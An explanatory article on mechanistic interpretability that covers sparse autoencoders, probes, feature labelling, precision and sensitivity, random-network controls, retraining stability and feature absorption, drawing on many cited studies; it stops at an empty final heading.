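# Neural network features that can be detected but not fully described, and what counts as understanding them

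## Features, detectors and labels

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. Researchers usually study features. A feature is a neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons, that they treat as representing one thing. They can now extract tens of thousands of features from a single layer of a language model and measure how strongly each one responds to every word of a text. Describing what a given feature responds to, or how it affects the model's output, is a separate task on which they have made much less progress.

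A feature in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, shows how a label can miss part of what a feature responds to. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses a public collection of about 32,000 features per layer, with short descriptions written by another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. One feature in layer 29 was described as "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin". Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and this feature seems to respond to the token "coff". The researchers gave the model the opening "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the". The model normally went on to write about a coffin, but when they suppressed the feature, it used words like "casket" instead.

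A formula gives this feature's value on every token, which shows exactly when it was active. The description fitted only some of what activated the feature and some of what the feature did.

### Neurons and directions

At each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A neuron is one position in the list. Many neurons stand for more than one thing, so a researcher can't go down the list and give each a single name. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

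The usual remedy is to look at directions instead of single neurons. The 512 activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights, one for each neuron, and the point's position along it is a single number that can be read like a neuron's activation. In a famous early example using word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", which suggests that something like gender has its own direction.

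Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that a network uses directions that don't line up with its neurons because it has more features to represent than dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction if the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and two seldom occur together. In one of the toy networks, with features absent 90% of the time, training arranged five features as a pentagon in two dimensions.

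This arrangement is called superposition. On this account, a neuron is polysemantic because several feature directions have components along its axis. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

### Two ways to build a detector

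A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary is learned, so nobody has to say in advance what should be in it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version of the encoder:

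c = ReLU(M**x** + b)

Here **x** is the list of activations. Each row of M is one direction in the dictionary, so M**x** measures how far **x** lies along each direction. The offsets b shift these values, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output, c, has one number per dictionary entry. A decoder then reconstructs **x** by adding the directions together, each in proportion to its number in c. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the numbers in c, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations from their small model, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries.

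In the pentagon example, five directions of length 1 are spaced 72 degrees apart in two dimensions, and every offset is −0.4. If the input has only property 1, at strength 1, then **x** lies along direction 1. The five readings are the cosines of the angles between **x** and each direction: 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.4 from each and setting negative results to 0 removes the interference, leaving c = (0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0).

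When properties 1 and 3 occur together, their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along direction 2. The readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and c = (0, 0.22, 0, 0, 0). Entry 2 is active although property 2 is absent, and entries 1 and 3 stay at zero although their properties are present. An arrangement that relies on sparsity produces such errors when the inputs are less sparse than it requires.

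Later designs change the rule for when a feature counts as active. In a JumpReLU SAE, each entry is zero unless it exceeds its own learned threshold. A Top-k SAE keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. So whether a feature is "on" for a given token depends partly on the type of SAE.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict a property chosen beforehand. The researcher collects text, marks the tokens that have the property (past-tense verbs, say), and fits weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is high on the marked tokens and low elsewhere. A linear probe, like an SAE entry, thus measures position along a direction. The difference is that researchers name what a probe detects before they train it, whereas they name an SAE entry only after training.

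A probe trained to detect a named property may detect something else, because what it learns depends on the negative examples as much as on the positive ones. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), who probed seven models for more than 100 properties in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give the example of politicians. If the training data contains politicians' names and random tokens, the probe may learn to recognise people in general, since few random tokens concern people who aren't politicians. If the data contains only the names of politicians and of other people, the probe cannot separate politicians from political content in general.

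Probes have the advantage that they can find information scattered across the entries of an SAE dictionary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares the two methods on Imagenette, a small set of labelled photographs, using a score that accounts for both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. A linear classifier on the original activations reached about 0.998, while the best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 for a Top-k SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU one. The size of the gap means little because the two methods had different supervision, but a property can evidently be easy to read from the activations even when no small set of dictionary entries captures it well.

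### Two things called detection

SAE entries and probes are both detectors, meaning computations on activations that signal whether some condition is present. People use "detect" both for a researcher finding that a feature is active and for the feature signaling that something is in the input, such as Arabic script or a mention of coffee.

The word "feature" also has two meanings. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that it sometimes means an internal component, such as a neuron or direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. They borrow terms from the philosophy of mind, calling the internal component the *vehicle* of a representation and whatever it represents the *content*. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknowns, makes the same distinction in plainer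 words. It defines a feature as a number that represents an input, a concept as a quality the input may or may not have, and an interpretable feature as one whose values track a single concept.

A researcher can detect an SAE feature exactly, because the feature is defined as active when its entry in c, computed by the encoder formula, is above zero. In the pentagon example, entry 2 was 0.22, so the feature was active. This does not establish whether entry 2 detects property 2, and on that input it did not. The exactness also applies only to the SAE. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) notes that neurons are part of the model itself, whereas SAE features are learned approximations of it.

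Checking how accurately a feature itself detects something would be routine with a list of what was present in each input. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this with artificial data. It generates activations from 16,384 known features in a 768-dimensional space, matches each SAE entry to its closest known feature, and scores the entry as a yes/no classifier. No such list exists for a real language model, so researchers have to start with a guess about what the feature responds to, and that guess is its label.

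### How features get their labels

With tens of thousands of features per layer, people cannot write the labels by hand. Cunningham and colleagues used what is now the standard procedure. They gave a language model, GPT-4, passages on which a feature was active and asked it for a short description of the feature. The model then had to predict the feature's activity on other text from the description alone, and they scored the label on those predictions. One of the first five labels from their layer-1 dictionary is "legal terms and court case references". Another, less tidy, describes a feature that is active on the number 5 and, more weakly, on personal names and some nouns.

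Looking only at the passages that activate a feature most, though an obvious choice, can make the feature seem more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to respond to one thing in these top examples, while unrelated material appears at lower activations. For their own evaluation, they therefore sampled evenly across the whole range of activations, from zero to the maximum.

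Examples of activity also cannot show where a feature fails to respond, no matter how many one reads. Ronge and colleagues stress that the examples contain no information about what the feature does to the output. They also found some labels that are hard to take seriously, such as one about "climate change and its impacts" for a layer-15 feature that was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

### Precision and sensitivity

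Precision and sensitivity measure two ways a label can be wrong. *Precision* is the share of a feature's activations that fit the label, and *sensitivity* is the share of tokens fitting the label on which the feature is active. Suppose a feature labelled "Arabic script" is active on 1,000 tokens in a text, 900 of them Arabic, and the text contains 3,000 Arabic tokens. Its precision is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, and its sensitivity is 900 out of 3,000, or 30%. The label would look excellent to someone reading through the feature's activations, even though someone using the feature to find Arabic would miss 70% of it.

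The pattern of errors can indicate what has gone wrong. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that low precision with high recall (the machine-learning term for sensitivity) points to a neuron that is polysemantic or that responds to something more general than the property in question. High precision with low recall may mean that the neuron responds to a narrower property, such as French nouns rather than French text in general.

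Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script whose precision depended on how strongly it was active. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when it was strongly active (above 5 on its scale). Its sensitivity was also imperfect. In a sample of examples, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature was active on those five.

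Tian and colleagues measure sensitivity without using a label. They give a language model a feature's known examples, have it write ten new texts of the same kind, and count how many activate the feature. They avoid labels because when a feature fails to activate on text written from its label, the feature may respond inconsistently or the label may be too broad. Of 1,347 features in Google's Gemma 2 2B whose labels had scored well, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts. The sample excluded rare features and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples, so the result is little evidence about either group.

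Papers use "specificity" in different senses. Bricken and colleagues mean that the context is usually present when the feature is on, which is precision. Ronge and colleagues test specificity by starting from the inputs. They wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee and checked that a coffee feature in layer 18 became more active as relevance rose. Their usage is closer to the one in medical statistics, where specificity is the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative. Precision and medical specificity can differ widely when the property is rare. If the text above had 100,000 tokens, the Arabic feature would be silent on 96,900 of the 97,000 that aren't Arabic. Its specificity in the medical sense would be 99.9%, but one in ten of its activations would still be a false alarm.

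### What a feature does

Precision and sensitivity concern what activates a feature. To learn what a feature does, researchers use interventions, in which they deliberately change an internal state and observe the output. Bricken and colleagues found that setting the Arabic feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They also fixed a feature at a high value while the model wrote, and the resulting text matched their interpretation of the feature. Changing a feature to push the output in a particular direction, as in the coffin experiment, is called steering.

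Intervening on a feature can help correct its label. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that was active almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them, since other features handled those in words like "we'll" and "don't". Removing the feature from the model's activations mainly lowered the probability of a following "s", as in "let's" or a possessive. Judged by precision alone, "apostrophes" is a decent label, but "apostrophes that an 's' is likely to follow" is closer to what the model uses the feature for.

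### What counts as a feature

Researchers have never agreed on what a feature is. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first was any function of the input, which seemed too loose because "cat" and "car" look like features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. The second was a property of the input that humans understand. They resisted this one because a network might find something real that we don't understand yet. Their example was AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, discovering a chemical structure unknown to its users. The third was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote the paper with this definition in mind, though they admitted it was slightly circular. It works for curve detectors, which appear in many vision models, but is of little help with features that researchers have seen only in superposition.

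Later authors have not agreed on a definition of "feature". Gurnee and colleagues define it as an interpretable property that most humans would recognise, a definition that Elhage and colleagues had resisted. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit components among the things now called features, and treats the confusion as a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Barez and colleagues allow that a concept "need not admit a natural human description", but introduce features as representations of human-interpretable concepts, which would rule out the AlphaFold case by definition.

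It seems better to use "feature" in its plainer sense, to mean a neuron or direction treated as one unit of what the network represents. This leaves open whether anyone can put that unit into words. If a feature had to be understandable to count as one, the definition would rule out the interesting case, a feature that researchers can detect but not describe.

A sentence like "the model has a coffee feature" can combine three separate claims. The first is that the feature exists, meaning that the dictionary entry corresponds to something the model uses. There is some evidence of this for the layer-29 feature, since suppressing it changed the output in a way that fits its activity. The second is that the label is right, and "references to coffee" is wrong for this feature. The third is that someone understands the feature's role in the model's computation, and a changed word in a sentence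 about a funeral is far from enough to show that. Even a correct label would not have been enough. Ronge and colleagues found two more features labelled "references to coffee", in layers 6 and 19, and all three differed both in what activated them and in the effects of steering them.

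## When a detected feature is real and reliable

Anyone who says that a model has a coffee feature is assuming that the detector found something in the model. It may instead have found something in the text, or something that depends on how researchers trained it. These possibilities are easy to overlook because detectors nearly always return a result. An SAE trained on any set of activations will contain features, and a probe will get some answers right on almost any labels.

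Researchers have three main ways to check whether a detected feature is real and reliable. They can run the same analysis where there should be nothing to find and see whether the result disappears. They can retrain the detector and see whether it finds the feature again. They can also test whether the feature is active on all the inputs it should respond to, since a feature that misses many of them detects something narrower than its label suggests.

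### Control tasks for probes

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell the two apart. Their probes sorted words into 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random category, so "dog" might always be category 12. Because the categories are random, a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its category. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

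They tried this on ELMo, a language model of the time:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units could also learn nearly all of the random categories, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The probe could have memorised the real task, though this doesn't prove that it did. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which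 would help a probe that memorises.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this one. The control task gives "love" the same category everywhere, although the word is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The best way to solve such a task is simply to memorise each word's category. This makes the task quite unlike a real linguistic one, so the gap between the scores on the two is harder to interpret.

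A control works best when it targets a shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict which states will work when patched, meaning copied into another computation. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but mismatches labels and states. A probe can beat this control only by distinguishing working states from failing ones at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5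 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### SAEs on random networks

SAEs are trained without labels, so the usual control is to randomize the model's weights rather than shuffle labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the randomized models' activations, then labelled and scored the features in the usual automated way. Although a random network has learned nothing, in many settings its features got label scores similar to those from the trained model.

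The likely reason is that the structure was already in the text. A random network still treats a token the same way each time it appears, so an SAE can find a feature for the token "coffee" even though the network has learned nothing. Consistent with this explanation, when Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced the input for each token with fresh random noise, the label scores fell to about chance.

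The features themselves did differ between the random and trained networks. In the random networks, they tended to be active on only one or a few distinct tokens, at every layer. In the trained models, they were active on more and more distinct tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model were building more abstract features. Label scores don't measure this difference. The scores separated trained from random networks better when the models were small, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference with a one-layer model.

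*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a similar comparison. The trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher than an untrained model's on labels, but much higher at predicting a named property from a few SAE entries. So the trained model's features do contain more information, but a good label score is poor evidence of that.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random. One version froze the encoder at its random starting values, so training couldn't change which direction each feature reads. Another froze the decoder, and a third let the decoder's directions move only a little. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on labels against 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting named properties, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's output.

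This result is evidence against treating such scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's own features. It is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the third version is far from random. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a component of up to 0.6 in a direction learned during training. That is large in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions usually have a cosine near 0.

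Their test on artificial data is stronger evidence. They generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some common and most rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the best, a Top-k SAE, recovered 43%. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well using features other than the ones that generated them.

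### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise will give about 50 positive results.

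*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a worse form of the same problem. It uses "dead salmon" for any case where a complete analysis still returns an explanation when run on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Correcting for the number of tests removes only the easy cases. In the harder cases, the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

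The paper therefore proposes a test against random networks. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomised copies, and count the copies that score at least as well as the original. If that number is *k*, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, p is 1/101 (about 0.01) if none matches the trained network. If 30 match, p is 31/101 (about 0.31), and the result is little evidence that training produced the feature.

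Two of the paper's experiments use BERT, an older language model. Probes could tell positive from negative film reviews well above chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. Layers that fail can still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the vectors that represent the input tokens and remains after passing through random layers. The control isolates the part that the trained layers added.

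In a third experiment, a feature passed the comparison with a randomised model. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations for their names. The input vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and the output of the last randomised layer accounted for about 38%. By the final layers, probes did clearly better on the trained model than on the randomised one, so the trained model had built some representation of location beyond what it started with.

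Random networks can't solve the deeper problem the paper raises, however, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence equally well. Suppose a network has two internal nodes, A and B, which both copy an input X that is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher who tests explanations by switching off everything they leave out will find that "A does it", "B does it" and "A and B both do it" all predict the output perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation makes matters worse because it eliminates the correct one, that both do it. Another intervention helps. If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which "B does it" fails to predict. Forcing B to 1 while X is 0 likewise rules out "A does it". In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the explanations.

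SAEs can have a version of this problem, because many different dictionaries may reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Retraining the SAE is a direct way to check for this.

### Training the SAE again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction (which determines when it is active) and by decoder direction (which it contributes to the reconstruction) both gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance because unrelated directions in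 such a large space are nearly at right angles.

For an SAE with about 32,000 features on a small Pythia model, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for one with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature's closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the other SAE would not have found it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model actually uses.

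In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across them. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. More training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8%.

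The unstable features mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features were active less often, and this still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable features did. Unstable features also tended to respond to simpler things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

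Even so, the instability isn't just noise, because the unstable features of one SAE lay largely in the same region of activation space as those of the others. This region had fewer dimensions than the one the stable features occupied. The SAEs seem to have found the same region but divided it along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen in a test with 100 artificial features, 20 of them squeezed into two dimensions and the other 80 given room to spread out. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the 20 only about a quarter of the time. It is unknown whether the same mechanism accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

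When SAEs were retrained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although their labels could still score well. Recurrence is therefore a better test than label scores of whether a feature reflects something the model learned in training. It cannot establish that a feature is correct, because a method with a consistent bias will repeat its mistakes. In the same study, older ReLU SAEs had fewer than 1% unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

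### Feature absorption

One such bias, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls feature absorption, makes features fail on particular inputs. It occurs when one feature implies another. For example, a feature for the word "short" implies the feature for words that start with S.

Suppose that a model represents "starts with S" along a direction **s** and "short" along a direction **t**, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. On the token "short", its activations are **s** + **t**. Most SAEs learn their encoder and decoder directions separately, which leads to the following:

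1. In the dictionary a person would want, one entry stands for **s** and another for **t**. On "short" both are active with a value of 1. The SAE pays a penalty on the sum of its active values, here 2.
2. The SAE can do better by turning the "short" entry's decoder direction so that it points halfway between **s** and **t**. This entry can now reconstruct **s** + **t** alone, with a value of about 1.41, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41.
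3. The "starts with S" entry must now stay off for "short", or the reconstruction would contain too much **s**. The encoder can arrange this by reading along **s** minus **t**, which gives 1 on "sun" but 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower, so training favours this solution. Anyone who looks through the first entry's activations will see only words starting with S, and can't tell from them that the entry fails to activate on "short".

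Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the SAE's version of it absorbed the more general one. They then found the "short" case in Gemma 2 2B. A layer-3 feature was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which activated a feature of its own. The "short" feature overlapped a fifth as much as the layer-3 feature with the "starts with S" direction that a probe had found, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount of information about the first letter. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's tendency to answer S when asked for the first letter of "short". Switching it off made little difference if they first removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction.

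"A is for Absorption" reports absorption, where a more specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. Larger and sparser SAEs had more of it. The count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where a single other feature had clearly taken over. These misses hardly matter for a feature that detects first letters, but a feature for harmful requests could also miss a particular sort of request if that sort is common enough to have its own feature.

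### Measuring sensitivity without a label

Absorption is one reason features miss inputs. Tian and colleagues measured how common misses are, whatever the reason. Their test, described earlier, uses ten newly written texts per feature instead of a label. They drew 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million entries, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and kept 2,061. A feature qualified if it had at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens of text and remained active on at least 90% of those examples after the researchers cut them to ten tokens on either side.

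Most of the remaining features did well. Of the 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer. Label scores correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24), so a high label score is a poor guide to whether a feature will respond when it should.

Human judges tested whether some generated texts had failed to activate their feature because the language model wrote bad examples. They compared 102 texts with the feature's known examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed, the judges called 79% indistinguishable from the known examples and only one unrelated. For texts that had activated the feature, they called 83% indistinguishable. The test was small, and one of the judges was an author of the paper, but the failures do seem to come from the features rather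 than from badly written texts.

Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got larger in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Larger SAEs reconstruct activations better and their features get better labels, but the lower sensitivity is a real drawback. These averages cover only the features that passed the filters, which removed 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest. Nobody knows how sensitive the removed features are.

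A high score leaves room for absorption, too. Ten new texts full of words starting with S may well not include "short".

### What happened with published coffee features

The studies above average over many features, whereas Ronge and colleagues looked closely at individual features from the public collection for Llama 3.1 8B. Some were reliable. The layer-18 coffee feature was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Another feature, labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness", was active on such words and, when amplified, made the model write sadly about summer.

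Others were much like the "coff" feature. A feature labelled as being about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Another was supposed to respond to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", but it was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself and active on "cup of poison". A third, labelled "words related to coffee", responded to "frappuccino" and "arabica" but to none of the other coffee terms in the test. Some features activated by far most strongly on the marker that opens every text, which has nothing to do with their labels.

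Layer 18 alone had five features with coffee in their labels. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture, and measured how strongly all five features responded. If the labels captured real differences, the intended feature should have responded most strongly to each list, but it did so for only two of the five.

Amplifying a feature could be just as unpredictable. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer. The model named tennis only when the amplification was stronger.

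The researchers chose these examples, so the examples can't be used to estimate how many published features are like this. They do show that a label in a public database doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested the feature on the inputs where it might fail.

### Whether an unreliable feature is still useful

One could reply that none of this matters much in practice, because a feature could be useful even if it misses some inputs or would not reappear in another SAE. A smoke alarm, for example, is useful even if it misses some fires.

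For some purposes, a feature only needs to be reliable when it is active. The Arabic feature from the earlier example has a precision of 90% and a sensitivity of 30% in a text of 100,000 tokens, 3,000 of them Arabic. When the feature is active, the probability that the token is Arabic rises from 3% to 90%. A researcher who wants to find examples of Arabic, or to notice that a model's training data contains some, can use this feature whether or not another SAE would have found it.

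When the feature is inactive, the probability that what it detects is present falls only from 3% to about 2.1%. A feature like this can show that something is present but is nearly useless for showing that it is absent.

More data doesn't fix the misses that absorption causes, because they aren't random. If another feature has taken over "short" from a "starts with S" feature, the "starts with S" feature will miss that word every time. If the misses were random, a feature with 30% sensitivity would have about a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten Arabic tokens. To recover the missed cases, one can add the features that took over, if they are known, or train a probe on the original activations. On the first-letter task, none of the public Gemma SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested had a feature that performed as well as a linear probe.

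A test of usefulness also needs a control, such as the same method run on a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a method can do well on a practical benchmark even when its results don't reflect anything the network has learned. The film-review probes, for example, worked about as well on random networks. That's fine for someone who only wants to sort reviews, because the answer is in the text. It would be a serious problem for a probe meant to detect deception, because the text may look honest and the signal has to come from the model.

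## How well a description fits a feature

A feature can pass all of these checks and still have the wrong label. To test a label, researchers compare the texts that activate the feature with the texts that fit the label. They can compute the first set with the encoder formula, but the second is harder to determine because someone has to judge whether a passage is, say, "about fantasy games".

### The Arabic-script feature

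Bricken and colleagues got around this by choosing a few features whose labels a program could check. Arabic script occupies known blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. For any piece of text *s*, they estimated

log( P(*s* | Arabic script) / P(*s*) )

This score is a computable stand-in for the label "Arabic script". It compares how likely *s* is in Arabic-script text with how likely it is in the training data as a whole. A score above zero means that *s* is more likely in Arabic-script text than overall. Arabic is 0.13% of the data, so a token that occurs only in Arabic text is about 770 times as common there as overall, which is the highest ratio possible.

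The Arabic label fits nearly all of the feature's strong activations but only 25% of the weakest. That 25% is still about 190 times the share of Arabic in the data, so the weakest activations aren't random, but the label doesn't explain the other three quarters of them.

Bricken and colleagues argue that the strong activations matter most. In their one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, and most of this feature's total activation came from Arabic text. They admit that for larger models the argument rests partly on conjecture. It also doesn't apply when someone uses the feature as a yes/no detector with a threshold of zero, because a weak activation then counts as much as a strong one.

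Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activation correlated with the stand-in at 0.74. The square of this is about 0.55, so the stand-in accounts for roughly half of the variation in the feature. Some of the mismatch comes from how the model splits text. Many Arabic characters take two tokens, and the feature usually responds only to the last one, while a different feature responds to the first. "The last token of an Arabic character" would fit better than "Arabic script", though few people would think of it.

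The stand-in program can also be wrong. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, the program looked for long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. It missed sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases, even though the feature responded to them. For most labels, no such program exists. Bricken and colleagues say they picked these features partly because they were easy to check, and that text about fantasy games, for example, would be much harder.

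### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

For other labels, researchers usually have a language model judge them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They used simulation, described earlier, in which GPT-4 writes a label and then predicts activity from the label alone. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

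Most labels scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. The notes also describe a stricter test from Bills and colleagues' paper, which runs GPT-2 with the neuron's real activations replaced by the predicted ones. A label scores 1 if the output stays the same, and 0 if the predictions do no better than always using the neuron's average. This tests whether the label captures what affects the model's output, but it takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation.

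A simulation score depends on the simulator as well as the label. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns. A good label can also score badly if the simulator misreads it.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the numerical predictions with yes/no questions. In *detection*, a judge model uses a label to predict whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge predicts whether these are the ones that activate the feature. A label that gives the right word but not the right context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

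Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 features costs about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper version of simulation. On 81 labels, fuzzing matched human ratings better than simulation did (a rank correlation of 0.69 versus 0.60), and detection matched them about as well as simulation (0.59).

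Paulo and colleagues also tested how the choice of examples affects a label. Labels based only on the strongest activations were better for identifying passages that didn't activate the feature, but worse for identifying passages that activated it weakly. Labels based on the whole range covered more weak activations but were sometimes too broad to be informative. Researchers who both write and score labels using only the strongest examples will never see that the labels do worse on weak activations.

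### Errors in high-scoring labels

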